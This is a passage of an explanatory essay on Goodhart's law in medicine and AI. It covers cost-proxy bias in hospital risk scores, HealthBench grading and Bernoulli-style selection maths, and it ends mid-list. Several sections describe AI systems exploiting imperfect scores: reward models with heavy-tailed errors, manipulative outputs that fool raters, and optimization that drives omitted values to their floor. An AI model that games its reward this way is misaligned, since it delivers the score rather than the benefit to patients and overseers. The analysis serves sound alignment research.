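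A count of illnesses is still a proxy. An illness enters the count only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor probably look healthier than they are. The count also doesn't measure who would benefit from the program, which is what the hospital wants to know. Someone with six well-managed illnesses may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two that nobody is managing. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

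Doctors had a say in who joined, and they caught a few of these mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing names at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than its white patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This shows that a better target was available at little expense, but not how many hospitals adopted one or whether their patients did better.

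New York regulators told Optum, the company behind the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. According to Government Technology, hospitals used the product, Impact Pro, under contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. Saving money was part of those hospitals' goal, which helps explain why a cost forecast seemed a natural choice.

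*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked the federal agency for health care research to review the use of race and ethnicity in medical algorithms. A federal anti-discrimination rule followed in 2024, separate from the one on disability and the value of life. It requires the organizations it covers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other tools to support care decisions, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *New HHS Rule Strengthens Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Civil Rights in Health*. PlainStamp's compliance guide *HHS Section 1557* dates this duty from May 2025 and listed it as still in force a year later. The duty will achieve little unless hospitals also examine what their software predicts, because a search for any use of race would have found none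 in Impact Pro.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a number

The risk score measured only costs, and did that well, whereas *HealthBench* measures thousands of different things. OpenAI released it in 2025 to test language models on 5,000 realistic health conversations. The model writes the next reply in each one. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, more than 48,000 in all, covering such things as accuracy, completeness and clear communication. A reply earns up to 10 points for each criterion it should meet and does, and loses up to 10 for each one that describes a mistake it makes.

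A second language model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The conversation's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. The tested model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Suppose the woman with the bad knee tells a chatbot that her knee hurts at night and asks whether to keep up her 9,000 steps. A doctor might write these criteria:

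- The reply tells her to walk less until the pain settles, and to see a doctor if it doesn't: 7 points.
- It asks whether the knee swells or gives way: 5 points.
- It uses plain language: 3 points.
- It recommends a daily anti-inflammatory drug without asking about stomach ulcers or kidney disease: −6 points.

The highest total is 7 + 5 + 3 = 15. A terse, technical reply that meets only the first criterion gets 7/15, or 47%. A fuller reply that meets all four gets (15 − 6)/15, or 60%, even though its advice about the drug could put her in hospital. If the doctor had given the mistake −10 points instead of −6, the fuller reply would have scored 5/15, or 33%, which is lower than the terse one.

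So the ranking can depend on a weight that one person chose. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench's doctors set these weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to trace. But a guideline for knee pain doesn't specify how many points a reply should lose for confusing the patient.

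A score also doesn't have to be a plain sum. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each case, a reply gets no credit unless it reaches a minimum coverage that doctors helped to set. This stops a model from collecting points for a few easy items in a poor answer. HealthBench also has a smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only 34 important criteria that several doctors confirmed.

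The grader is another possible source of error. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's decisions agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agree with one another, the technology news site The Decoder reported. That is limited reassurance, because doctors don't agree with one another very well. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that in MedHELM, a separate set of medical tests, a panel of language models reached an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, while clinicians reached only 0.43 among themselves. Random disagreements matter little over 5,000 conversations, but a preference shared by the grader and the doctors, such as one for long and thorough answers, would bias the scores like the scale that reads 3 kg high.

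### The scores in 2026

HealthBench is now too easy to be much use for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and combines medical tests, ran eight models on HealthBench and dropped it in November 2026 because the models' scores were too close together. The project kept HealthBench Professional, the successor that OpenAI released in April 2026.

The successor has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear at 3.5 times their natural rate. The test also adjusts scores for length because longer replies can otherwise earn extra points.

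On a test of clinical tasks, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By September, the best score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement was 63.4, for the new model, followed by 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI designed the test, ran every model in that comparison and used one of its own models as the grader, though it has published the test so that others can check.

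The doctors' 43.7 is the most puzzling of these numbers. Other doctors wrote the criteria, yet working doctors with all the time they wanted earned less than half the available points. Perhaps they write poor answers, or perhaps the criteria require more than a busy colleague needs. In the second case, a model can beat doctors by including things that would make little difference to the patient. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. The models' results have weak spots too. *InclusionMed* reports that its ten highest-ranked models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions.

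*InclusionMed* combines HealthBench Professional with four other tests into an index from 0 to 100, on which 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, narrowly ahead of two Claude models. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth for reasoning but twentieth for carrying out tasks, so a hospital choosing by the overall score could easily pick the wrong model for its purpose. All five tests concern the work of health professionals or administrators, and none mainly measures how well a model helps patients and the public, such as the woman with the bad knee.

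### When members of the public ask the questions

A reply can help a user only if they ask the right question, understand the answer and act on it. HealthBench grades the text of a reply, so it doesn't measure what the user does next.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, ten in all, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had one of three language models to help them. The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

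Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in at most 44.2%, no better than the people without a model.

The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it didn't reach participants in conversation. Participants left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a correct possibility alongside wrong ones, and people couldn't tell which to believe. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues also tried using a language model to play the patient, which would be a cheap way to add conversation to a test like HealthBench. The simulated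 patients did better than the real participants, so they didn't reveal the problem.

The study also used a proxy, with healthy people reading about somebody else's symptoms standing in for patients. Someone in pain may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from the spring of 2024, and a current model might generate better questions. A higher HealthBench score wouldn't show that it does, though, because the models in this study could already give most of the right answers.

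### Clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes in Nairobi

GPT-4o did much better as an assistant to clinicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that ran in the background at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. As a clinician filled in the patient's record, GPT-4o checked each step and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal brought up a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

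The company gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic from January to April 2025. The comparison covers 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. About 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it, or about one fewer for every 14 visits.

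These ratings measure care far more directly than a HealthBench score, because they concern real patients. But the doctors rated the written records without seeing the patients. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a fever but didn't write it down would look as if she had never asked. Longer notes could therefore explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, since clinicians in both groups had to record what they prescribed.

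Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the records. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, larger than the reduction the doctors found. The researchers mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason. A language model had been commenting on the clinicians' notes for weeks, so the clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. The doctors' ratings are therefore better evidence, even though the doctors often disagreed with one another.

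Penda also measured patients' outcomes by telephoning them eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect an effect that small, so it doesn't show whether the tool helped patients.

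The two measures are only loosely connected. By the doctors' standard, about half of visits included a treatment error, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days. Many complaints in primary care clear up on their own, so good treatment can do little to raise the share of patients who feel better. Some errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, may cause harm later or to other people.

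The follow-up calls also asked whether patients had since gone to another pharmacy or clinic on their own. Among patients prescribed inappropriate medication, 7.9% had done so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. If Penda had judged care by how few patients went elsewhere, the clinicians who prescribed inappropriate medication would have scored better.

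## Why does a score stop tracking the goal once it is pushed up?

The hospital risk score and HealthBench had gaps before anybody tried to raise them. Once somebody does try, the gap usually grows. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the clinic they might look like this:

- Regressional: the AI system picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and the prediction is highest partly because of a lucky error.
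- Extremal: the system picks a plan far outside anything in the old records, where more steps no longer go with better health.
- Causal: the system raises step counts, but in the records walking was a sign of good health and not the source of it.
- Adversarial: somebody who gains from high scores, such as a nurse on a bonus, finds a way to raise them without helping patients.

Several of these can happen at once. The regressional kind affects every imperfect score, and it is also the easiest to work out exactly.

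### Selecting for lucky errors

Suppose a plan's predicted score is its true benefit to the patient plus an error. The benefit and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The system drafts 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The winning score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Half of the score's variance comes from the benefit, so on average half of any score is benefit and the other half is luck. That makes the winning plan's true benefit about 1.77 on average. If the clinic could see the benefit directly, it could choose a plan with an average benefit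 of 2.51.

The loss is smaller when the score is more accurate. With an error variance of 0.25, the winning plan's benefit rises to about 2.24. In both cases, that benefit is 2.51 times the correlation between score and benefit, which is 0.71 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

The plan with the highest score is still the best choice. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* makes this point about trials of charitable programs, using the same numbers. A program that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, while one that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5. Choosing from more plans also helps. The best of 1,000 plans has an average score of 4.58 and an average benefit of 2.29. The gap between score and benefit is 2.29, up from 1.77 with the best of 100, but the patient is still better off.

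But the score does become a worse guide. Its correlation with benefit is 0.71 across all plans but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because those plans have similar scores and differ mostly by luck. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal errors this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving while the correlation fades.

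*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant introduced the four kinds, objects that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law. The objection is fair if the law is about harm, but the regressional kind is the simplest example of the law if it is about a measure losing its link to the goal.

### The optimizer's curse

A clinic that expects a benefit of 3.55 and gets 1.77 will be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect this, even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options and normal errors, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the paper first reported.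 For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, a 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option chosen for its highest estimate, and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate overshoots its true value by at least as much as B's does. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's overshoot averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

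The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. This holds in the clinic example, where every prediction is equally reliable. But when some estimates are much less reliable than others, the decision can be bad too. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, one of the bad five gets the highest estimate by luck, so picking the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, while picking at random would lose only $5.

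The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when a powerful AI system optimizes an imperfect statement of human values. The system looks for outcomes that score very high, which are disproportionately ones the statement overrates. This happens even if the system has no ill will. A more capable system searches more options, so it finds smaller and stranger mistakes in the statement.

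Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. In the ten-action example, this would discount the $100 estimates almost entirely. But Arbital points out that the remedy assumes the prior expectations and the reliability figures are right, and a wide enough search will find the options where they are wrong. An easier precaution, from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is to measure the winner again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. This gives an unbiased forecast, although it doesn't change which plan won.

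### What ordinary noise cannot do

In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth tries to build a simple model in which optimizing for almost the right thing is worse than not optimizing at all, and finds it surprisingly hard. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, selecting harder on the proxy still improves the goal on average.

So ordinary noise mostly wastes effort. In the example with equal variances, the clinic drafted 100 plans to get a benefit of 1.77. If it could have measured the benefit directly, 16 drafts would have been enough.

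Wentworth instead attributes real harm to trade-offs. His example is the old story of the Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it made. That number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because extra machines don't affect the size or strength of each nail. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mold, because a smaller mold produces more nails by making each one smaller. Even a smaller mold does no harm at first if the factory is making giant, useless nails. Harm becomes possible once the factory has made all the improvements that have no downside and can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. Wentworth expects most real systems to be near that point already, since people rarely argue about improvements without a downside.

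A reply to his post illustrates the idea with geometry. Suppose x is steps, y is comfort, and the clinic wants to maximize x + y, but x² + y² can be at most 2. The best plan has x = y = 1, for a total of 2. If the clinic measures only steps, it pushes x up to about 1.41, which forces y down to 0, and the total falls to about 1.41. The score has no random error, so the loss comes entirely from leaving out comfort.

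### Rare, very large errors

Noise does more damage when the errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose the clinic's software predicts the benefit of 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly, but a glitch adds a huge amount to the prediction for the remaining one. The amount varies each time, and the glitch is unrelated to how good the plan is. The table compares the winning plan's average true benefit in this case and in the earlier one, where every prediction had a normal error.

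| Plans drafted | Normal errors | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The software with the glitch is better for up to 100 drafts. By 10,000 drafts, at least one plan is almost certain to have a glitch, and the software picks the plan with the largest one, so the patient in effect gets a plan chosen at random. A clinic that tested both systems only on small batches would buy the software with the glitch, even though it is the worse choice for large batches.

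Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. Normal distributions have light tails. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that fewer than 1% of draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. With light tails, a very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly good plan with a fairly lucky error. With heavy tails, it usually comes almost entirely from one extreme part, which is the error if the errors have the heavier tail.

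*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this in theorems. It assumes the score is the goal plus an independent error, and that the selector accepts only options that score above some cutoff. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the cutoff rises, the expected goal falls back to the average it would have without selection. (The exact condition on the errors is slightly stronger than heavy tails.) If the errors have tails about as light as a normal distribution's and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

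*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" for the case where pushing up the score achieves no more of the goal than before. One reader objected that this isn't much of a catastrophe. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. As long as the score's errors are independent of the goal, selecting for a high score can't make the expected value of the goal lower than not selecting at all.

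El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As the score is pushed up, the goal rises at first, then drops back sharply. Their rule of thumb for safe selection is to keep at least the top 49% of candidates when the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

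These figures depend heavily on the assumed errors. By the same rule, a clinic whose score has a correlation of 0.71 shouldn't select at all, yet with normal errors it gained a lot by keeping one plan in 100. Even with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the goal also had a heavy tail, selection began to backfire only when it was much stricter, in one case at about one candidate in four million. A clinic can't tell which situation it is in from the correlation alone.

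### Why a penalty on KL distance doesn't help

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL distance. They hope the scores will remain accurate if the model stays close to its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. However high an average score we ask for, and however small a KL distance we allow, some version of the model reaches that score within that distance.

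For example, suppose that the clinic's reward model has no upper limit on its scores, and that the chance of an error of at least t points is 1/t³. One plan in a billion has an error of 1,000 points or more. If training raised that to one plan in a hundred, the average score would rise by at least 10 points, with a KL distance of only about 0.15 nats. By comparison, best-of-100 can move a model by up to 3.6 nats. Errors of a million points or more occur in one plan in a billion billion. If training raised that to one in 100,000, the average would again rise by at least 10 points, but the KL distance would be only about 0.0003 nats.

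The bigger the error, the less often the system needs to produce it to raise the average score by a given amount. KL distance is an average of logarithms, so a huge increase in the frequency of something that stays rare adds almost nothing to it. In the second case, 99,999 patients in 100,000 get the same kind of plan as before, so their health doesn't improve, although the average score rises by 10 points. With light-tailed scores, however, a small KL distance allows only a small gain in the average.

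The theorem shows that such a system exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise the score and the KL distance together. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each of two open models. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 passages written by another language model. The results looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of outputs would have required a KL distance of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, but a few tens of thousands of samples would almost never include an error that occurs once in a billion.

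An upper limit on the reward removes the problem in principle, and the clinic's health score already has one, at 100. But a limit can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks, where much of the real profit or loss comes from rare, extreme days. A capped reward gives the system no incentive to account for the size of those gains and losses.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the penalty instead. It uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL distance as a limiting case and can penalize large increases in likelihood much more heavily. In the clinic example, the order-2 version gives a distance of about 11.5 for the 1,000-point errors and 18.4 for the million-point errors, so the bigger error now receives the larger penalty.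 Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that this kind of penalty keeps the expected reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, it also kept the score closer to the intended reward than a KL penalty did.

The drawback is that the system can't become much more likely to do anything the original model hardly ever did. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this point about a closely related penalty, and concludes that the method will probably be useful only if the original model is already capable. If the original model would almost never suggest the best treatment for a patient, the penalty rules out that treatment along with the errors.

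### When errors depend on the goal

All of the reassuring results for light tails rely on the doubtful assumption that errors are independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao's team at OpenAI saw the true reward fall under heavy optimization, which independent, light-tailed errors can't explain. Kwa's team suspects that answers with high error are also worse answers. A reviewer of the original post gives a reason to expect this, noting that an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not if it contains extremely skillful manipulation. Such an error comes from the content of the proposal, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

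For normal distributions, dependence changes little. Majka and El-Mhamdi let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive when large errors tend to go with good plans. As long as a is larger than b, the expected goal at very high cutoffs is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × the cutoff

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each point of score. With c = 0.25 it rises by 0.71, and with c = −0.25 it rises by a full point. The goal keeps rising in all three cases because two jointly normal quantities, unusually, have the same straight-line relationship at the extremes as in the middle.

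Other kinds of dependence are much worse. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the goal has a normal distribution with variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of the goal, so the score seems unbiased. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from options with goal values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, and selection can't raise the expected goal above 1. If every option had errors with a variance of 4, the expected goal would rise without limit as selection became stronger.

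When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, selecting for a high score can drive the goal down. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and low values of the goal go with large errors. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal falls toward 0, its minimum. With one choice of error tail, raising an already high cutoff tenfold cuts the expected goal about a hundredfold. The expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the case where error and goal are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a goal that can be arbitrarily bad. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heavier for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal gets worse without limit.

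Nobody has shown that real scores follow these distributions. But the distributions show that checking whether a score is right on average and how widely its errors scatter isn't enough to establish that it is safe to maximize, though both checks are common. The remaining three mechanisms are practical ways that a score's error comes to depend on what somebody does.

### Plans outside the old records

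In the extremal case, the score is accurate over the range the clinic has seen but fails when patients are pushed far beyond it. Suppose that walking s thousand steps a day gives a benefit of 10s − s²/2. The clinic's past patients walked between 2,000 and 6,000 steps, with benefits of 18 and 42 at the two ends. A straight line between those two points is never off by more than 2 in that range, so the clinic has no reason to doubt it. For 20,000 steps, the line predicts a benefit of 126, but the true benefit is 0 because the benefit peaks at 10,000 steps and then falls.

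Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency". More data from the same patients would help only if it were good enough to reveal the slight curve. They contrast it with a change of regime, where even a perfect description of the old range would not predict the change. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the instrument was designed for. Blood pressure can also change regime. Lowering a high reading is good for most patients, but if the system keeps adding medication, the patient will at some point faint when she stands up.

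### Signs that aren't causes

Suppose half of the clinic's patients are well, walk 8,000 steps a day and rate their health at 80, while the other half have heart failure, walk 4,000 steps and rate their health at 40. In the records, 4,000 extra steps go with 40 extra points of health. If the system persuades the patients with heart failure to walk 8,000 steps, they will still have heart failure. The extra walking may do them good or harm, but the records don't show which, because the disease lowered both numbers. Some drugs that improved a laboratory measure have failed to help patients for the same reason.

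The effect on health and the score depends on where the clinic intervenes. Treating the disease improves health and raises step counts, as the clinic wants, but the remaining differences in steps are then a weaker indicator of who is healthy. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between scores on two different tests. Giving a tired patient a stimulant raises her step count by acting on something between health and walking, but doesn't change her illness. Editing the step count in the database changes only the score.

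A score can stop tracking the goal even when the person in charge understands perfectly how the two are related, because acting on that relationship can change it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a company that builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something similar with a recommendation algorithm. Each simulated user had a fixed underlying taste, but also grew to like whatever the algorithm had already shown. The score underestimated how strongly this happened. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the score and the users' actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which would look good in most tests. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of 986. The best version available reached 56,539. (They present this as an illustration and not as evidence about real platforms.)

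### People who exploit the score

The adversarial case needs a second party with its own goals. Suppose a company supplies the clinic with draft plans and earns more from plans that include its supplements. It knows the clinic will pick the plan with the highest predicted score, so it holds back profitable plans whose predictions are low by chance and submits those whose predictions are high by chance. Profit and score are unrelated across all the plans the company could write, but they are correlated among the plans the clinic accepts, and much of that correlation comes from the clinic's own selection. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law.

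Manheim and Garrabrant separate it from the cobra effect, in which the people in charge create the problem by offering a reward. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward makes the other party want a high score in addition to whatever it already wanted. That party then looks for something that affects the score, had never varied before, and has nothing to do with the goal.

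In the clinic, that could be who wears the watch. If the insurer starts paying patients for high step counts, the woman with the bad knee can lend her watch to her grandson and collect the payment without walking. The clinic might not learn this from its old records, because no patient in them had a reason to lend out the watch.

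## When does raising the score make things worse than leaving it alone?

If the woman with the bad knee lends her watch to her grandson, her score stops tracking her health, but her health gets no worse and the clinic has only wasted its effort. If a score's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the score can sometimes do real harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the "strong Goodhart" regime. Even a score with no errors can leave people worse off if raising it uses up something the score omits.

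*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world. A budget limits how much she can have altogether, and each feature has a minimum value. An AI system changes the world step by step to raise a score that counts only some of the features.

### Why omitted features fall to the floor

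Their first theorem concerns a system that settles on the highest score the budget allows. Every omitted feature must then be at its floor.

Suppose the clinic's score counts fitness and omits comfort. The plan with the highest score then leaves the patient's comfort at its floor. If comfort were even slightly above the floor, the system could reduce it a little more and spend the freed part of the budget on fitness, which would raise the score. This is true even if a large loss of comfort yields only a tiny gain in fitness, because the score doesn't count the lost comfort.

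The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that every feature uses up some of the budget, so giving up any one of them always leaves more for the others. One NeurIPS referee complained that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work" with little explanation. The complaint is fair, because comfort and fitness don't always compete. A patient in agony stops walking, so keeping her pain bearable helps a system maximize her steps. The theorem better describes things that compete with walking however little of them is left, such as her free time.

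It isn't always bad for the things a score leaves out to end up at their lowest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this "may not even be suboptimal", and Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example that fits the clinic. Suppose a patient values pain relief twice as much as convenience, and her treatment can provide five points of the two combined. Maximizing a score that counts only pain relief gives her five points of relief and no convenience, which is the plan she would have chosen anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that whether a proxy becomes harmful depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

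Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example in which raising the score eventually leaves things worse than they started. The designers of a website that recommends posts care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a score that counts only revenue and engagement. Maximizing it yields about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimization step by step, the true total rose for a while, leveled off and then fell below its starting value. The same happened whichever two features they put in the score.

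### One score, two starting points

Whether the final result is worse than doing nothing depends on where the person started. Neth shows this with only two features, x and y, which we can call fitness and comfort. True value is x + y, the score is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra point of a feature doubles the share of the budget it needs, so the best plan splits the budget evenly. It spends 10 on each feature, which gives x = y = 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. The plan with the highest score cuts comfort to 0, which still takes 1 from the budget, and spends the remaining 19 on fitness. Both x and the true value are then 4.25.

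Take a patient who starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. The table follows one route the system could take.

| Stage | Fitness (the score) | Comfort | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spend the unused budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up one point of comfort | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Give up a second | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first gain in fitness takes away none of her comfort, because she wasn't using the whole budget. After that, each point of comfort she gives up adds less fitness than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. She ends up 1.75 worse off than if the clinic had left her alone.

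A second patient starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. Putting the unused budget into her fitness raises it to 4 and her true value to 6. If the system then gives up her comfort in the same way, her true value also ends at 4.25, slightly above where it started. Both patients would end with the same score, so the clinic couldn't tell from the score which one it had harmed.

Neth separates two kinds of loss. The ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best possible one, and is 2.40 for both patients. The actual proxy loss compares the final state with the start, and is 1.75 for the first patient and −0.25 for the second. The ideal loss helps decide whether a better goal is worth the effort. If the clinic could find out what its patients really want and pursue that instead, it should do so even for the second patient, as long as the effort is equivalent to a loss of less than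 2.40.

### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition, called Compactness, that guarantees harm whatever the score and wherever the person starts. It concerns all the states that are within the budget and at least as good as some chosen level of true value, ignoring the floors for now. However low that level is, these states must not stretch on forever in any direction. In other words, anyone who changes the world far enough in one direction ends up over budget or below the chosen level.

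Their second theorem shows that if Compactness holds and the floor under an omitted feature is low enough, full optimization pushes true value below any chosen level. Conversely, they proved that without Compactness, a system can push at least one incomplete score as high as possible while true value keeps returning to a reasonable level.

Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it holds in the two-feature example, yet the second patient ends up better off because her comfort cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −1, she would end at about (4.29, −1), with a true value of 3.29, worse off than at the start. So the harm depends on how low the floor is, which Compactness does not restrict.

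The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true goal that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than 0, then every feasible state is at least as good as 0, and without the floors, the amounts in those states can fall without limit. Neth shows this by converting x + y into a grade between 0 and 1 that rises whenever x + y does. The ranking of plans stays the same, the best plan is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing fitness does the first patient the same kind of harm as before. But compactness, which held for the total, fails for the grade. A condition that depends on how we scale the goal can't explain the harm.

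### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
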